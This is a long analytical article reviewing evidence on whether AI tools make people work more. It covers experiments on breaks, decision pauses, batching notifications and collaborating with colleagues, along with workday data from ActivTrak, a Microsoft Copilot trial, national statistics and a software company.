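In *6 причин, почему ИИ заставляет нас работать больше* ("6 reasons why AI makes us work more"), published on the Russian site Lifehacker, Kopylova credits the study to experts from Harvard Business Review, Berkeley and Yale. Counts places both researchers at Berkeley, and Harvard Business Review only published their article. The error doesn't change the advice, but naming three famous institutions makes a single study by two people look like a broad consensus.

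Other outlets overstate how firmly the researchers established their conclusions. OMR's *Why AI is Increasing Workload Instead of Reducing It* (2026) describes a "measurable" intensification, but no account of the study gives a figure for it. A manager might look for the study's metric to use at their own company and would not find one. Tech Times UK's *AI Was Supposed to Make Work Easier* (2026) has a headline about AI users working up to 90 minutes longer a day, directly above a line about the Berkeley research. The 90-minute figure comes from an analysis by the software company ActivTrak. The article's summary calls the Berkeley research separate, but anyone who reads only the top of the article will probably connect the two.

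Small writes that fatigue and burnout "offset any productivity gains", which would be a reason to give up on the tools. ITPro is closer to the researchers' warning that burnout and weaker decisions could reduce the gains. If the gains are only at risk, it makes sense for managers to keep using AI and limit the workload.

According to Jacobs, the researchers warned that companies could become "burnout factories" if they introduce AI without adjusting workloads. The phrase is probably a journalist's, because the Romanian article uses almost the same words without attributing them to the researchers, and the passages that Harford and Rumage quote from the magazine article do not contain it. Jacobs also cites Anine Aarvold Harto, a Norwegian systems developer, who said that when a two-day task shrinks to two hours, her employer expects her to produce more. Even if the advice to adjust workloads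 did not come from the researchers, it is useful because managers who follow it would change the amount of work as well as its rhythm.

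## Experiments on pauses, batching and contact with colleagues

Ranganathan and Ye do not appear to have tested their measures, but other researchers have run experiments on something similar to each one. They have given workers short breaks, asked experts to argue against a figure, delivered phone notifications in batches, and compared people who worked with AI, with a colleague, or with both. Much of this work predates ChatGPT, and none of it involved AI agents running all day, so managers have to judge how much of it applies.

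Many of the results are standardised differences, written *d*. This is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores typically spread. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If a treatment has an effect of 0.35 and scores follow a bell curve, about 64% of the people who receive it do better than the average person who does not. An employer with hundreds of staff might care about an effect of that size, but a single employee could easily miss it.

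### Rest breaks

Ye's intentional pause is a step in making a decision, so evidence that rest breaks help people recover does not show that the pause works. Rest still matters to her argument, because workers at the company she studied had begun prompting AI during their breaks.

*Give me a break!* (Albulescu, Macsinga and colleagues, 2022) pooled experiments on breaks of up to ten minutes, with 2,335 participants in 22 samples. People who took the breaks felt more vigorous (*d* = 0.36) and less tired (*d* = 0.35) than the control groups. The effect on performance was smaller (*d* = 0.16), with a confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.37, so the true average effect may be zero.

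The effect on performance depended on the type of task. It was *d* = 0.56 after clerical tasks, in only two studies, and 0.38 after creative tasks, in three. Across nine studies of mentally demanding tasks, such as memory tests and mental arithmetic, performance did not improve (*d* = −0.09). Checking whether an agent's code does what it should is probably closer to these tasks than to clerical work. A manager who introduces short breaks to reduce mistakes in review may therefore see no change, even if staff feel better.

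Longer breaks improved performance more, by about 0.07 for each extra minute, and Albulescu and colleagues suggest that recovery from very draining work may take more than ten minutes. But the length of the break varied with the type of work, so it is hard to tell which mattered. The shortest breaks, of eight to ten seconds, all followed memory tests, while the ten-minute breaks in the performance studies consisted of exercise for office and call-centre staff.

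Half of the samples consisted of students. The reviewers rated only four of the 22 studies as having a low risk of bias, and only two studies followed participants after the experiment ended. The results therefore provide little evidence on whether breaks prevent exhaustion that builds up over months.

In 19 of the 22 samples, the break had nothing to do with work. Albulescu and colleagues also cite earlier research that links work-related activities during breaks to lower well-being and worse sleep and mood. Someone who spends a break writing a prompt or watching an agent's progress is not taking the kind of break these experiments tested. Work in the experiments also generally stopped when the person did, whereas an office worker may come back from ten minutes' rest to find three more agent outputs to check. A manager who wants breaks to help as they did in the experiments would be sensible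 to agree that nobody has to deal with those outputs straight away.

### Stopping to think before a decision

Ye's suggestion that someone raise a counterargument before a decision has a long history in psychology. In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) attributed several biases to people's failure to consider possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs. To correct this, they induced people to consider the opposite in two experiments with about 150 participants. One examined how people take in new evidence about social issues, and the other how they test an impression of someone's personality.

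Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer applied the technique to anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to drift toward a figure they have just seen. In a real-world setting, they found that the figure influenced experts less when the experts listed arguments against it. AI tools constantly produce such figures. If a tool estimates that a feature will take two days to build, the team could list reasons the estimate might be wrong before promising a customer a date.

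The experts came up with the arguments themselves, which is encouraging for teams without a natural dissenter. However, an expert risks little by arguing against a number. People in a meeting may keep their best objections to themselves if a senior manager has already announced a preference.

*Considering the opposite* appeared decades before anyone had an AI tool at work, but *To Trust or to Think* (2021) deals with AI advice directly. It reports a test of "cognitive forcing functions", features that make people reason for themselves before they accept a recommendation, for example by asking for their own answer first. These features reduced overreliance (following the AI when it is wrong) significantly more than the usual alternative of showing an explanation alongside the recommendation.

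People tended to like and trust a system less when they performed better with it, so a manager who asks staff whether they enjoy the pauses may drop a version that works. The benefit was also greater for people with a high "need for cognition", who enjoy effortful thinking. They may already be the employees most likely to question a recommendation, so the colleagues who most need a pause could benefit least from it.

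*To Trust or to Think* leaves open how much forcing is best and when it should come. Timing is harder to decide with agents. Someone who receives a single recommendation can commit to an answer before seeing it, but an agent may take dozens of small steps before anyone looks at the result, and stopping it at each one would remove most of the reason for using it. Before starting the agent, a team could instead write down what a good result would look like and what would make them reject it. This extends the idea and would need its own test.

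More recent evidence suggests that human judgement is most needed when choosing between ideas. *The Cybernetic Teammate* describes an experiment with 791 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. Participants came up with five product ideas and chose one to develop. Pairs of colleagues without AI chose their best idea about half the time, compared with about 37% for people with AI, whether alone or in pairs, and 20% for picking at random.

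The paper offers some possible reasons. AI tends to affirm what people propose, whereas colleagues disagree and create friction. People may also take in an idea less deeply when AI helped write it. Overconfidence is at most part of the explanation, because participants with AI were 9.2 percentage points less likely than people working alone without it to expect their solution to rank in the top tenth.

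The AI users were worse at selecting ideas but still ended up with better ones, because all their options were better to begin with. The moment of choosing still seems like a good time to pause, especially now that teams can easily generate many options. But nobody in the experiment took a structured pause, so it doesn't show whether one would improve selection.

### What switching between tasks costs

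Sequencing depends on the idea that a person who switches tasks leaves part of their attention behind on the first one (UW Bothell, *Sophie Leroy*). Sophie Leroy, a management scholar, calls this "attention residue".

*Why is it so hard to do my work?* (Leroy, 2009) reports two experiments in which people found it difficult to move their attention away from an unfinished task and performed worse on the next one. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes an experiment in which participants worked on a word task and then appraised CVs. Those who had finished the word task under time pressure did better on the CVs than those who had not finished it or had finished it without time pressure. They were also the most confident that the word task was complete. Leroy's theory is that finishing against a deadline gives people a sense of closure, which frees their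 attention.

This suggests that how a team closes tasks matters, as well as how often it switches between them. Work with AI is easy to leave unfinished, because a worker can always ask for another version of a draft, and each running agent is a task still open. Silencing notifications between nine and eleven would not help much if the worker spends those two hours wondering what four agents are doing. Ye's advice to move projects forward in coherent phases fits Leroy's results better, if each phase has a definite end. For example, a team might agree to accept each draft at the 11:30 review, reject it, or send it back once with instructions.

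Managers should not take the result as a reason to hurry people. Leroy studied two short tasks, and a deadline that brings closure once may become a strain when people face ten a day. The experiments also didn't cover tasks that continue without the person, as they do when an AI agent is working on them. Workers who trust the agent might stop thinking about the task quite easily, while those who expect the agent to go wrong might find the task harder to forget than work they had paused themselves.

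For unavoidable interruptions, Leroy and her colleague Glomb recommend a "ready-to-resume" plan, which the University of Washington describes as a short note on where to pick the work up, what problems remain and what has to wait. Writing it takes about a minute. In the invented working day with nine tasks, each interruption led to three minutes of lost concentration. If a one-minute note prevented that loss entirely, it would save a net 18 minutes over the day, the same as grouping the interruptions into three blocks. The real saving would probably be smaller, but an employee can write the note without anyone else's agreement.

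### Trials of batching

Trials of batched notifications and email come closest to Ye's advice about AI outputs. *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being* (Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues, 2019) studied 237 smartphone owners in India, most of whom had jobs. Participants installed an app that controlled their notifications. After an ordinary week, the researchers randomly assigned them to two weeks of receiving notifications as usual, every hour, three times a day (at 9 a.m., 3 p.m. and 9 p.m.) or not at all. Everyone could still open an app to check for messages.

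The table gives the effect of each schedule compared with normal delivery. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Outcome (*d*) | Three batches a day | Hourly batches | No notifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inattention | −0.65* | −0.16 | 0.10 |
| Stress | −0.56* | −0.12 | 0.07 |
| Self-rated productivity | 0.58* | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Anxiety | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.56* |
| Phone-related fear of missing out | 0.43* | 0.32 | 0.60* |

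Receiving notifications in three batches a day made people more attentive and less stressed, and they unlocked their phones about a third less often. Hourly batches made people feel less interrupted but had little other effect. Participants whose notifications were switched off entirely were more anxious and no more attentive than the control group, apparently because they worried about what they were missing. Fitz and colleagues suspect that participants' lack of control over the app's settings made this worse.

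The benefits of three daily batches are moderate, and the evidence for them has weaknesses. The researchers compared nearly thirty outcomes without adjusting for multiple comparisons, so a few of the differences could be due to chance. Participants rated their own productivity. The researchers excluded another 108 people who started the experiment but completed too few surveys, although dropout was similar across the groups. When asked several weeks later, participants did not report noticing the effects, so an employer who tries batching can't rely on staff to say afterward whether it helped.

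In *Checking email less frequently reduces stress*, Kushlev and Dunn (2015) tried a similar limit on email with 124 adults, about two-thirds of them students. Each participant spent one week checking email three times a day and another checking as often as possible, in random order. They actually checked about five times a day in the limited week and 13 times in the unlimited one. According to UBC Department of Psychology's *Checking your email less can help reduce stress*, people find it hard to resist looking.

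Average daily stress was lower in the limited week, at 1.46 compared with 1.55 on a scale from 0 to 4. That is a drop of about 0.16 standard deviations. Kushlev and Dunn published a larger effect size, 0.37, because they used a conversion for repeated measurements of the same people. When participants looked back over the whole week, they reported the same stress under both conditions, and they did not feel more productive in either. Kushlev and Dunn describe the study as groundwork for later research, since they tested many outcomes and found a consistent effect only on stress.

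They had recruited people who sometimes felt overwhelmed by email and had some freedom to choose when to check it. Neither they nor Fitz and colleagues could change what other people expected of the participants, and both papers recommend trying batching with whole teams or organisations.

Wijngaards, Pronk and Burger (2022), in *For whom and under what circumstances does email message batching work?*, studied a month-long "email challenge" at a Dutch financial services company. The company invited four teams to handle email in at most three blocks a day, while three other teams carried on as usual. It chose the teams by location, not at random, because it feared that neighbouring teams would influence one another. Participation was voluntary, and the teams' managers attended the opening session.

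The teams that batched reported somewhat fewer interruptions, though the difference was not quite statistically significant. Their emotional exhaustion also fell compared with the other teams, by 0.29 points on a seven-point scale when the researchers analyzed changes in each person's score. That result was also of borderline significance. Two weeks after the challenge ended, the drop had shrunk to 0.11 points and was indistinguishable from zero, although 53% of participants said they were still batching. Batching had no effect on engagement with work.

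Batching helped people more if they received at least 25 emails a day, and less if they thought the company expected quick replies. Among the staff who answered the first survey, 71% thought it did. In the batching teams, 72% said client matters kept them from sticking to three blocks, 31% cited their own temptation to check, and 28% cited their colleagues. Some employees who made suggestions asked for clearer agreements about response times, such as a team rule that nobody has to answer immediately.

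Only 53 people completed the survey at the end of the challenge, and those who had the most email or felt pressure to reply quickly were more likely to have dropped out. But the results on reply times support the case for a team-wide norm.

Other research on batching and stress has had mixed results. Wijngaards and colleagues review a laboratory experiment in which batching reduced stress in emotionally stable people but increased it in those prone to worry. They also review a study of 40 office workers that used computer logs and body sensors and found no significant link between batching and stress. A team that introduces set times for reviewing AI outputs should probably let members who are prone to worry check them earlier.

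#### From email to AI agents

Agents differ from email in ways that could make batching easier or harder. Client matters were the main obstacle to batching at the Dutch company. They would get in the way less often with agents, because an agent's finished draft can usually wait.

People can use a quiet morning to start more AI agents, and none of the batching trials could have detected this. Participants in the email experiment received and answered about the same number of messages in both weeks, so batching changed the timing of their work but not the amount.

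The interval between batches is also a problem. Hourly delivery achieved little in the phone trial, whereas batches six hours apart helped, but a gap that long would let an agent's mistakes build up for most of the working day. Fear of missing something increased even with three batches, and it would be a reasonable fear for someone responsible for an agent that can alter files or contact customers. It would make sense to hold back routine outputs but let an agent interrupt if it is stuck or about to do something hard to reverse. The trials give no evidence on this mixed arrangement, though Fitz and colleagues acknowledge that some notifications matter more than others.

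The 9 p.m. batch in the phone trial suited people managing their personal phones, but an employer who wants to protect evenings would have to drop it.

### Working with AI, a colleague or both

Human grounding is harder to test than batching because it covers several kinds of contact. The Procter & Gamble experiment examined a related question, whether AI can replace some of what people get from working with a colleague. Between May and July 2024, staff spent a day developing solutions to real problems in their own business units. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without a tool built on the language model GPT-4. Each pair had one research and development specialist and one person from the commercial side, and they worked together over video. Participants with AI first had an hour of training.

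Independent experts rated the solutions without knowing who had used AI. The table shows how quality and emotions differed from those of people who worked alone without AI. The positive emotions measured were enthusiasm, energy and excitement.

| Way of working | Quality (*d*) | Positive emotions (*d*) | Solutions in the top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no AI | – | – | 5.8% |
| Pair, no AI | 0.24 | 0.27 | 9.5% |
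| Alone, with AI | 0.37 | 0.46 | 7.7% |
| Pair, with AI | 0.39 | 0.64 | 15.0% |

AI improved the mood of people working alone at least as much as a human partner improved the mood of those without AI. It also reduced their anxiety and frustration, which a human partner did not. Among people with AI, adding a colleague made almost no difference to the average quality of their work. At first sight, these results weaken the case for human grounding.

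Having a colleague seems to have mattered more for exceptional work. Pairs with AI were the only group to produce significantly more top-tenth solutions than people working alone without it. They were about twice as likely as individuals with AI to produce one, although that difference was of borderline significance (*p* = 0.06). A company that wants a few excellent ideas therefore has a commercial reason to keep people working together, though that reason may be weaker for a company that needs a steady supply of good ideas.

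The experiment also shows why contact between departments could decline. Without AI, research staff leaned toward technical solutions and commercial staff toward market-oriented ones, but this difference disappeared when they used AI. People who seldom worked on new products did about as well alone with AI as pairs that included someone experienced, so they would have less reason to consult an experienced colleague next time. This resembles the task expansion that Ye observed, but the evaluators judged only proposals, so the experiment did not cover the later stage, when an engineer has to repair a colleague's work.

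A one-day experiment can't settle Ye's concern that work may gradually become solitary. Participants were likely to be excited, since the tool was new to some of them and the company had promised to show the best proposals to business leaders. *The Cybernetic Teammate* also cautions that less friction between people may harm creative work in the long run. The researchers didn't test anything like a weekly check-in, where colleagues might discuss how much they have taken on.

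#### After the AI-assisted task

Other experiments have looked at how people feel when they no longer have AI to help them. In *Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human’s intrinsic motivation*, Wu, Liu and colleagues had some participants complete one task with generative AI and then another alone, while a comparison group completed both without AI. According to Fortune (2025), the four experiments had about 3,500 participants, whose tasks included drafting an email and writing a subordinate's performance review.

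AI improved performance on the first task, but the improvement did not carry over to the second. When people switched to working alone, they felt more in control, but their intrinsic motivation (interest in the task for its own sake) fell by 11% and their boredom rose by 20%.

These results are consistent with the good mood at Procter & Gamble, because people there reported their feelings at the end of a task they had done with AI, whereas Wu and colleagues also measured what came next. Ye's interviews showed a similar contrast between the moment of prompting and later reflection.

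In the business press, Harford recommends setting aside time without AI, but given the drop in motivation, employees who have just spent two hours using it may find unaided work dull. They might do better to start the day with unaided work. Talking with coworkers after an AI-assisted task might restore some of the lost interest, but Wu and colleagues did not test this.

*Designing human and generative AI collaboration* (2026) reports that people can become less satisfied and do worse work when they play a passive role in the early creative stages. The harm may be greater for strong writers. In an experiment with 225 university students, Mei, Brewis and colleagues found that ChatGPT made creative writing better but the experience of writing worse. This suggests that office workers should sketch their own ideas before starting an agent, at least for work they care about.

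There is less evidence comparing human and AI partners directly. *From humans to AI* cites earlier research in which people who worked with another person gained creative confidence and motivation, while those who worked with AI did not gain significantly. Corgnet, Fumagalli and Rezaei (2025), in *Human-AI interaction in the workplace*, have registered a trial in which participants design a book cover with either another person or ChatGPT. It began in December 2025, and the registry lists an end date of January 2029. Its main subject is intrinsic motivation, so it should show more clearly than the Procter & Gamble study what a human partner adds, although designing a book cover together is very different from a year of check-ins.

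Lower motivation may eventually affect health. *Workplace AI Usage, Intrinsic Motivation, and Job Burnout*, a two-round survey study, links AI use to later burnout through reduced intrinsic motivation. The researchers did not assign anyone to use AI, so other differences between heavy and light users could explain the link.

### Testing the measures together

None of these experiments combined decision pauses, batching and time with colleagues, though the measures might support one another. Batching worked less well at the Dutch company for people who felt they had to reply quickly, and a team conversation is the obvious place to agree that quick replies aren't required. Yet only 22% of participants there wanted to keep making such agreements with their team, compared with 66% who wanted to keep notifications off. If the choice is left to them, people may choose the part of the practice they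 can manage alone.

The measures could also compete for time. A focus window from nine to eleven removes two hours in which colleagues might have talked, and a pause before a decision requires several people to stop work at once. A team that adopted all the measures in the same week would not know which had helped and which had only taken up time.

A company could find out by randomly assigning teams to different combinations, but it would need many people. If the true effect on fatigue or stress is 0.35 standard deviations, about the same as the effect of short breaks, a simple comparison needs roughly 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.35², or 128, people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual significance level. The total, 256, is more than the entire staff of the company Ye studied. A trial that assigns whole teams would need even more people because team members influence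 one another, and testing several combinations would increase the number again.

By the same calculation, a pilot with ten people in each group could reliably detect only effects of about 1.25 standard deviations or more, roughly twice as large as the main benefits of batching phone notifications. If such a pilot shows no improvement, the manager learns very little about whether the measures work. An improvement is also weak evidence, since it could easily come from luck or the novelty of the scheme.

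A small pilot can still show whether people follow the new norms. In the Dutch trial, participants rated how often they kept to three email sessions a day, from 1 (never) to 7 (always). The average was 3.4 in the first weekly survey and 3.1 by the end of the month. Within a few weeks, a manager could collect similar ratings of how often people keep to review times for agents, and ask what got in the way before extending the practice to everyone else.

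## Work logs and records on whether AI lengthens the working day

Ranganathan and Ye's advice is worth the effort only if AI adds to people's work. They saw this happen at one company, with no comparison group. Work logs, which are software records of when people work and which applications they use, cover many more people, as do administrative records and time diaries. The most widely reported figures from work logs suggest that AI users have much longer days, but the comparisons behind them are weak. Studies that better isolate AI's effect mostly show smaller changes, with one large exception in the United States.

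### ActivTrak's two analyses

In March 2026, the software company ActivTrak (2026) published a report based on 443 million hours of computer activity by 163,638 employees between 2023 and 2025. For a smaller group of 10,584 people at 376 companies, it compared the 180 days before each person adopted AI with the 180 days after. Time spent on email rose by 104%, on chat and messaging by 145%, and on business management tools by 94%. According to ActivTrak's press release, *AI Is Accelerating Work, Not Replacing It* (2026), AI users' focused time, meaning uninterrupted work on a single task, fell by 23 minutes a day, or 9%, while non-users' hardly changed.

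ActivTrak's email figures are too puzzling to support Burleigh's (2026) claim in the Fortune article *AI promised supreme productivity, but it's actually straining workloads for employees* that AI was increasing strain for most employees. ActivTrak gives no comparison group for the figures, and they fit poorly with the rest of its report. It puts the increase at 27% or more in every category of work. If those categories made up the average productive day of 6 hours 36 minutes, the day would grow to nearly 8 hours 25 minutes. But across all employees, productive time rose by only 19 minutes in two years, although 80% of them were using AI by the end. ActivTrak also reports that collaboration time, which it defines to include chat and messaging, rose by just 5% after adoption.

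Employees spent an average of 0.8% of their hours in AI tools, or about four minutes in an eight-hour day. Such brief use seems unlikely to double the time someone spends on email, so something else may have changed around the same time. For example, many people may have adopted AI soon after starting a job, when their email was building up anyway.

Burleigh does not mention that the average workday in the same report fell from 8 hours 53 minutes to 8 hours 44. Since productive time rose, it filled more of the day, which fits part of what Ranganathan and Ye call intensification. But these figures cover everyone in the data, whether or not they used AI.

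The second analysis, ActivTrak's *AI Users Have Workdays Up to 90 Minutes Longer Than Non-Users* (2026), came out on 29 October and reached the press in November. It covers 9,140 knowledge workers at 467 companies between April and September 2026. AI users' workdays spanned 8.4 to 9.1 hours on average, compared with 7.6 hours for non-users, a gap of 48 to 90 minutes. The headlines used the higher figure.

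Tech Times UK reports that ActivTrak classed people as light users if they spent less than 10 minutes a day in AI tools, regular users if they spent 10 to 45 minutes, and heavy users if they spent more than 45 minutes over at least five sessions. Heavy users switched between applications 1.1 times an hour, against 0.95 for non-users, a 15% difference that amounts to roughly one extra switch every seven hours. Heavy users' uninterrupted sessions averaged 37.8 minutes, against 48.2 for light users. In March, ActivTrak had put the average focused session at 13 minutes, so the two analyses evidently measure focus differently.

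The type of tool may matter more than the amount of use. People whose AI was built into their main application switched 0.6 times an hour, less often than non-users, while those using AI in a browser switched 1.7 to 4.2 times an hour. A manager who wants to reduce switching could start with the type of tool, although people with different jobs probably use different tools.

ActivTrak sells the kind of software that produced these data and lists "Employee Activity Monitoring" among its products on its website. One of its main conclusions in March was that employers lack good measurements of how AI changes work, which also gives them a reason to buy from ActivTrak. The companies in its sample had already chosen to monitor their staff, and people may work differently when they know that software is recording them.

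### The span of a day and hours worked

ActivTrak defines a workday as the time between the first and last activity on an employee's computer, including lunch, school runs and anything else in between. Wilkins (2026), in *Employees Who Use AI End Up Working Vastly More Time Per Day*, treats this span as time worked, writing that AI users "put in up to 90 minutes more work each day".

Suppose an employee works from 8:30 to 5:00, five days a week. One evening a week, she also sends a prompt at nine, which takes 30 seconds. The span of that day grows by four hours. Her average workday for the week is then 48 minutes longer, which matches the lower end of ActivTrak's gap, although she has done only 30 seconds of extra work.

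The longer span may still matter, because a person who returns to work at nine in the evening has had less of a break. But a manager should respond to 30 seconds of work at nine by setting a norm about evenings, and to an extra hour and a half of work every day by assigning fewer tasks.

Heavy users also did 18 minutes more work outside scheduled hours than non-users, but such work made up almost the same share of the day in both groups, at 32.3% and 31.9%. That share is surprisingly large even for non-users, which suggests that the schedules in the software do not match the hours people normally keep.

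### Why busy people can distort the comparison

The November analysis compares people who use AI with people who don't. *AI Users Are Working Up to 90 Minutes Longer Every Day* (Gil, 2026) gives three possible explanations for the gap in working hours: people who already worked long hours may be more likely to adopt AI, AI may encourage people to take on more, or sorting through poor AI output may take extra time. The first would be a selection effect, meaning that people who choose to use AI already differ from those who don't.

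A hypothetical company of 100 employees illustrates selection. Half are busy and work nine hours a day, and the other half work eight. AI doesn't affect anyone's hours, but busy people are more eager to try it, so 40 of them adopt it, compared with 10 of the others.

| Group | Busy employees (9 hours) | Other employees (8 hours) | Average day |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI users | 40 | 10 | 8.8 hours |
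| Non-users | 10 | 40 | 8.2 hours |

The AI users work 36 minutes longer per day than the non-users, but AI has not lengthened anyone's workday. If AI shortened each user's day by 15 minutes, users would still work 21 minutes longer than non-users.

Random assignment solves this problem. If the company draws lots for 50 AI licences, each group will contain about 25 busy people and 25 others, and both will average about 8.5 hours. Any later difference too large to be chance must come from having the licence.

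Comparing the same people before and after adoption also helps, because a busy person who worked nine hours a day before AI and nine afterward shows no change. But if an employee turns to AI because a big project has just started, the project may lengthen the day, and the extra hours will look like an effect of AI. Researchers can subtract the change over the same months among colleagues who did not adopt AI. This removes the effect of anything that affected everyone, such as a busy season, but not the effect of a project that involved only the adopters.

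Two details suggest that selection explains a good part of ActivTrak's gap. If the range of 8.4 to 9.1 hours covers all three groups of users, even light users had days at least 48 minutes longer than non-users, despite spending less than ten minutes in AI tools. The heaviest users also may not have had the longest days, although one would expect them to if AI were stretching the day. If the after-hours shares refer to the span of the day, an extra 18 minutes implies a span of about 8.4 hours for heavy users, at the bottom of the range, but ActivTrak may have calculated the shares in another way.

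A year and a half earlier, ActivTrak (2025) had found that AI users' workdays were only eight minutes longer than non-users'. AI may have become more demanding since then, but the share of employees using it has also risen, from 58% in that report to 80%. The remaining non-users are probably a more unusual group, perhaps with more part-time staff or people who work largely away from a computer, and that alone could widen the gap.

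### Microsoft's randomised trial

The best evidence on whether AI causes longer working days comes from an experiment with Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Microsoft's email, meeting and document software. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) covers 7,137 workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. Each firm could buy only a limited number of licences and gave some of them out at random. Microsoft's software then recorded for six months how workers with and without these licences worked.

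| Hours per week | Before the trial | Change with access to Copilot | Change with regular use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 11.65 | −1.29 | −3.56 |
| Email outside working hours | 2.19 | −0.30 | −0.83 |
| Half-hour blocks free of email | 26.18 | +1.44 | +3.96 |
| Video meetings | 5.22 | +0.08 (not significant) | +0.19 (not significant) |

The access column compares everyone who won a licence with everyone who did not. The last column estimates the effect on people who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks, by attributing the group's whole time saving to them. If occasional users also saved time, the figures for regular use are too high.

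The trial contradicts ActivTrak's finding that AI doubled the time people spend on email. Workers with Copilot answered about as many email conversations as before, in less time, and did less email in the evening. They did not write significantly more documents, which Dillon and colleagues take as a sign that people were not taking on new responsibilities. Meetings did not get shorter. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), an earlier analysis of the trial, suggests that if AI makes meetings more useful, people may move more of their work into them.

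Dillon and colleagues did not measure total working hours, so employees may have spent the saved time on other work, including work in applications that Microsoft could not see. Half an hour without email may not be calm either, since a person could spend it switching between four AI agents. Several of the researchers work for Microsoft, which sells Copilot, though random assignment limits how much that could have influenced the result.

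The trial was also poorly suited to detecting the cycle Ye described, in which faster work raises everyone's expectations. Everyone at the company Ye studied had access to AI, but only about 12% of the median trial participant's close colleagues had Copilot, so the team's normal pace was unlikely to change much. If expectations did rise across a whole team, they would have affected people with and without licences alike, and comparing the two groups would have missed the effect. The trial therefore shows what an early AI assistant did for individuals while their colleagues mostly worked as before.

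### Denmark and the United States

National data can pick up changes in expectations that spread beyond one team. According to Dillon and colleagues, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025) that AI chatbots had no measurable effect on Danish workers' earnings or hours. Low use doesn't explain the result, since 41% of Danish workers in the occupations most exposed to ChatGPT had used it at work by the end of 2023. The result is strong evidence against a large, early increase in recorded hours. But administrative records usually wouldn't show that a salaried employee was sending prompts over dinner, or that someone's afternoons had become more hectic.

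Time diaries can capture unpaid work at home. In *AI and the Extended Workday*, Jiang, Park and colleagues (2025) used the American Time Use Survey, in which people account for the previous day in 15-minute intervals. Their main sample covers 124,385 people from 2004 to 2023 and leaves out the technology sector. The survey does not record whether anyone used AI, so they estimated each occupation's exposure by comparing descriptions of its tasks with the text of AI patents.

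After ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022, working time rose more in the exposed occupations. An occupation three-quarters of the way up the exposure ranking was associated with 3.75 more hours of work a week than one a quarter of the way up. People in exposed occupations also had less leisure time, especially for socialising, relaxing and travelling. Working time rose more where workers had less bargaining power, which supports the argument that employers or customers, not staff, often benefit from the time AI saves.

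An effect of 3.75 hours is suspiciously large for 2023. Dillon and colleagues cite a survey in which 24% of American workers had used generative AI at work by August 2024. If the share of AI users was 25 percentage points higher in the more exposed occupations, each additional user would have had to work 15 more hours a week for AI use alone to raise the average by 3.75 hours. Rising expectations could have affected non-users too, but other changes in those occupations after the pandemic probably explain at least part of the increase. The survey behind the estimate also samples different people every year, so it can't show whether any individual's day became longer.

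In *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), by contrast, AI users in professional jobs said AI had reduced their working hours by about 2.8%, or 67 minutes in a 40-hour week. The reported savings were larger in the occupations most exposed to AI, where Jiang and colleagues found the longest days. But it is easier to estimate how much faster a familiar task has become than to notice the small new tasks that fill the time.

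### Software developers before and after AI

Most of these data predate the widespread use of AI agents. The more recent *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026, by which time AI was writing about 90% of their code submissions. It compares each developer's output before and after adopting AI coding tools, and uses as a comparison group colleagues whose AI use did not change in those months. Selection was clear, since early adopters were already submitting nearly two standard deviations more code than their colleagues before they had AI.

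In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of code changes per engineer within a year, and the company reached it in the tenth month. Developers' working time seems to have grown much less than their output. They were active on 15.2 days a month, up from 14.1, and the share of activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%. He and colleagues estimate that the extra days account for at most a fifth of the increase in output.

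Even these modest increases may be overstated, because people who produce more leave more records of activity. A developer who works from nine to five and submits code at eleven and three appears to be active for four hours. If AI helps her submit six changes, the first might come at half past nine and the last at ten to five, so her recorded day nearly doubles even though her hours haven't changed. An AI agent that finishes a task at 9 p.m. can also leave a record of activity after the developer has stopped working.

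The study more strongly supports the idea that AI makes work denser, particularly for the people who check it. The number of code changes per reviewer doubled. Reviewers did not write more comments, but approved about twice as many changes without comment. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and automated review took over much of the rest. A manager who looked only at the length of the day would have missed most of these changes in reviewers' work. The company did not undo a larger share of code changes than before, so there is no clear sign that quality suffered.

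The company did not assign the tools at random, and some developers may have started working longer in the same month they adopted AI. The company also had a public target for output, whereas the extra work Ye observed began without one.

### What a manager could measure

Workload creep may change the number and type of tasks people do before it lengthens their day, so hours worked are a poor way to detect it. Many companies' project records already contain some of this information, such as how many coding tasks designers completed this quarter and a year ago.

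| Measure | What it could reveal | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks per person, by type | People taking on work from other roles | Small jobs that nobody records |
| Hours spent checking and repairing | Work that AI users pass to colleagues | Checking that people skip |
| Evenings with any work, per team | Loss of time to recover | Prompts from personal phones |
| Total hours worked | Longer days | A faster pace within the same hours |

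Managers should keep comparing these figures with those from before the change. ActivTrak's measure of burnout risk, for example, can improve even when nobody's workload has shrunk. It counts employees as at risk if they spend more than 75% of their time well above a daily goal for productive hours, which the employer sets. ActivTrak reports that this risk fell by 22%, to 5% of employees. But if an employer raises the goal because everyone is doing more, the measured risk will also fall.

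A company that introduces a new AI agent in stages can also get some evidence of whether the agent lengthens working hours. It could draw lots to decide which five of ten teams start first. Suppose average weekly hours rise from 41 to 43 in those five teams and from 41 to 42 in the teams still waiting. The waiting teams' increase reflects other causes, so the agent's apparent effect is one hour, not two. With only ten teams, a one-hour difference could easily be chance, but the comparison would at least keep the manager from blaming AI for extra hours caused by a busy season.

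### The cost to privacy

Detailed logs reveal a lot besides workload. The times of someone's first and last activity can show that they collect a child at three or can't sleep. Managers can also use the same data to check up on staff. ActivTrak advertises tools for balancing workloads alongside tools for checking whether staff keep to their schedules and come into the office. Employees can't know how their manager will use the logs next year.

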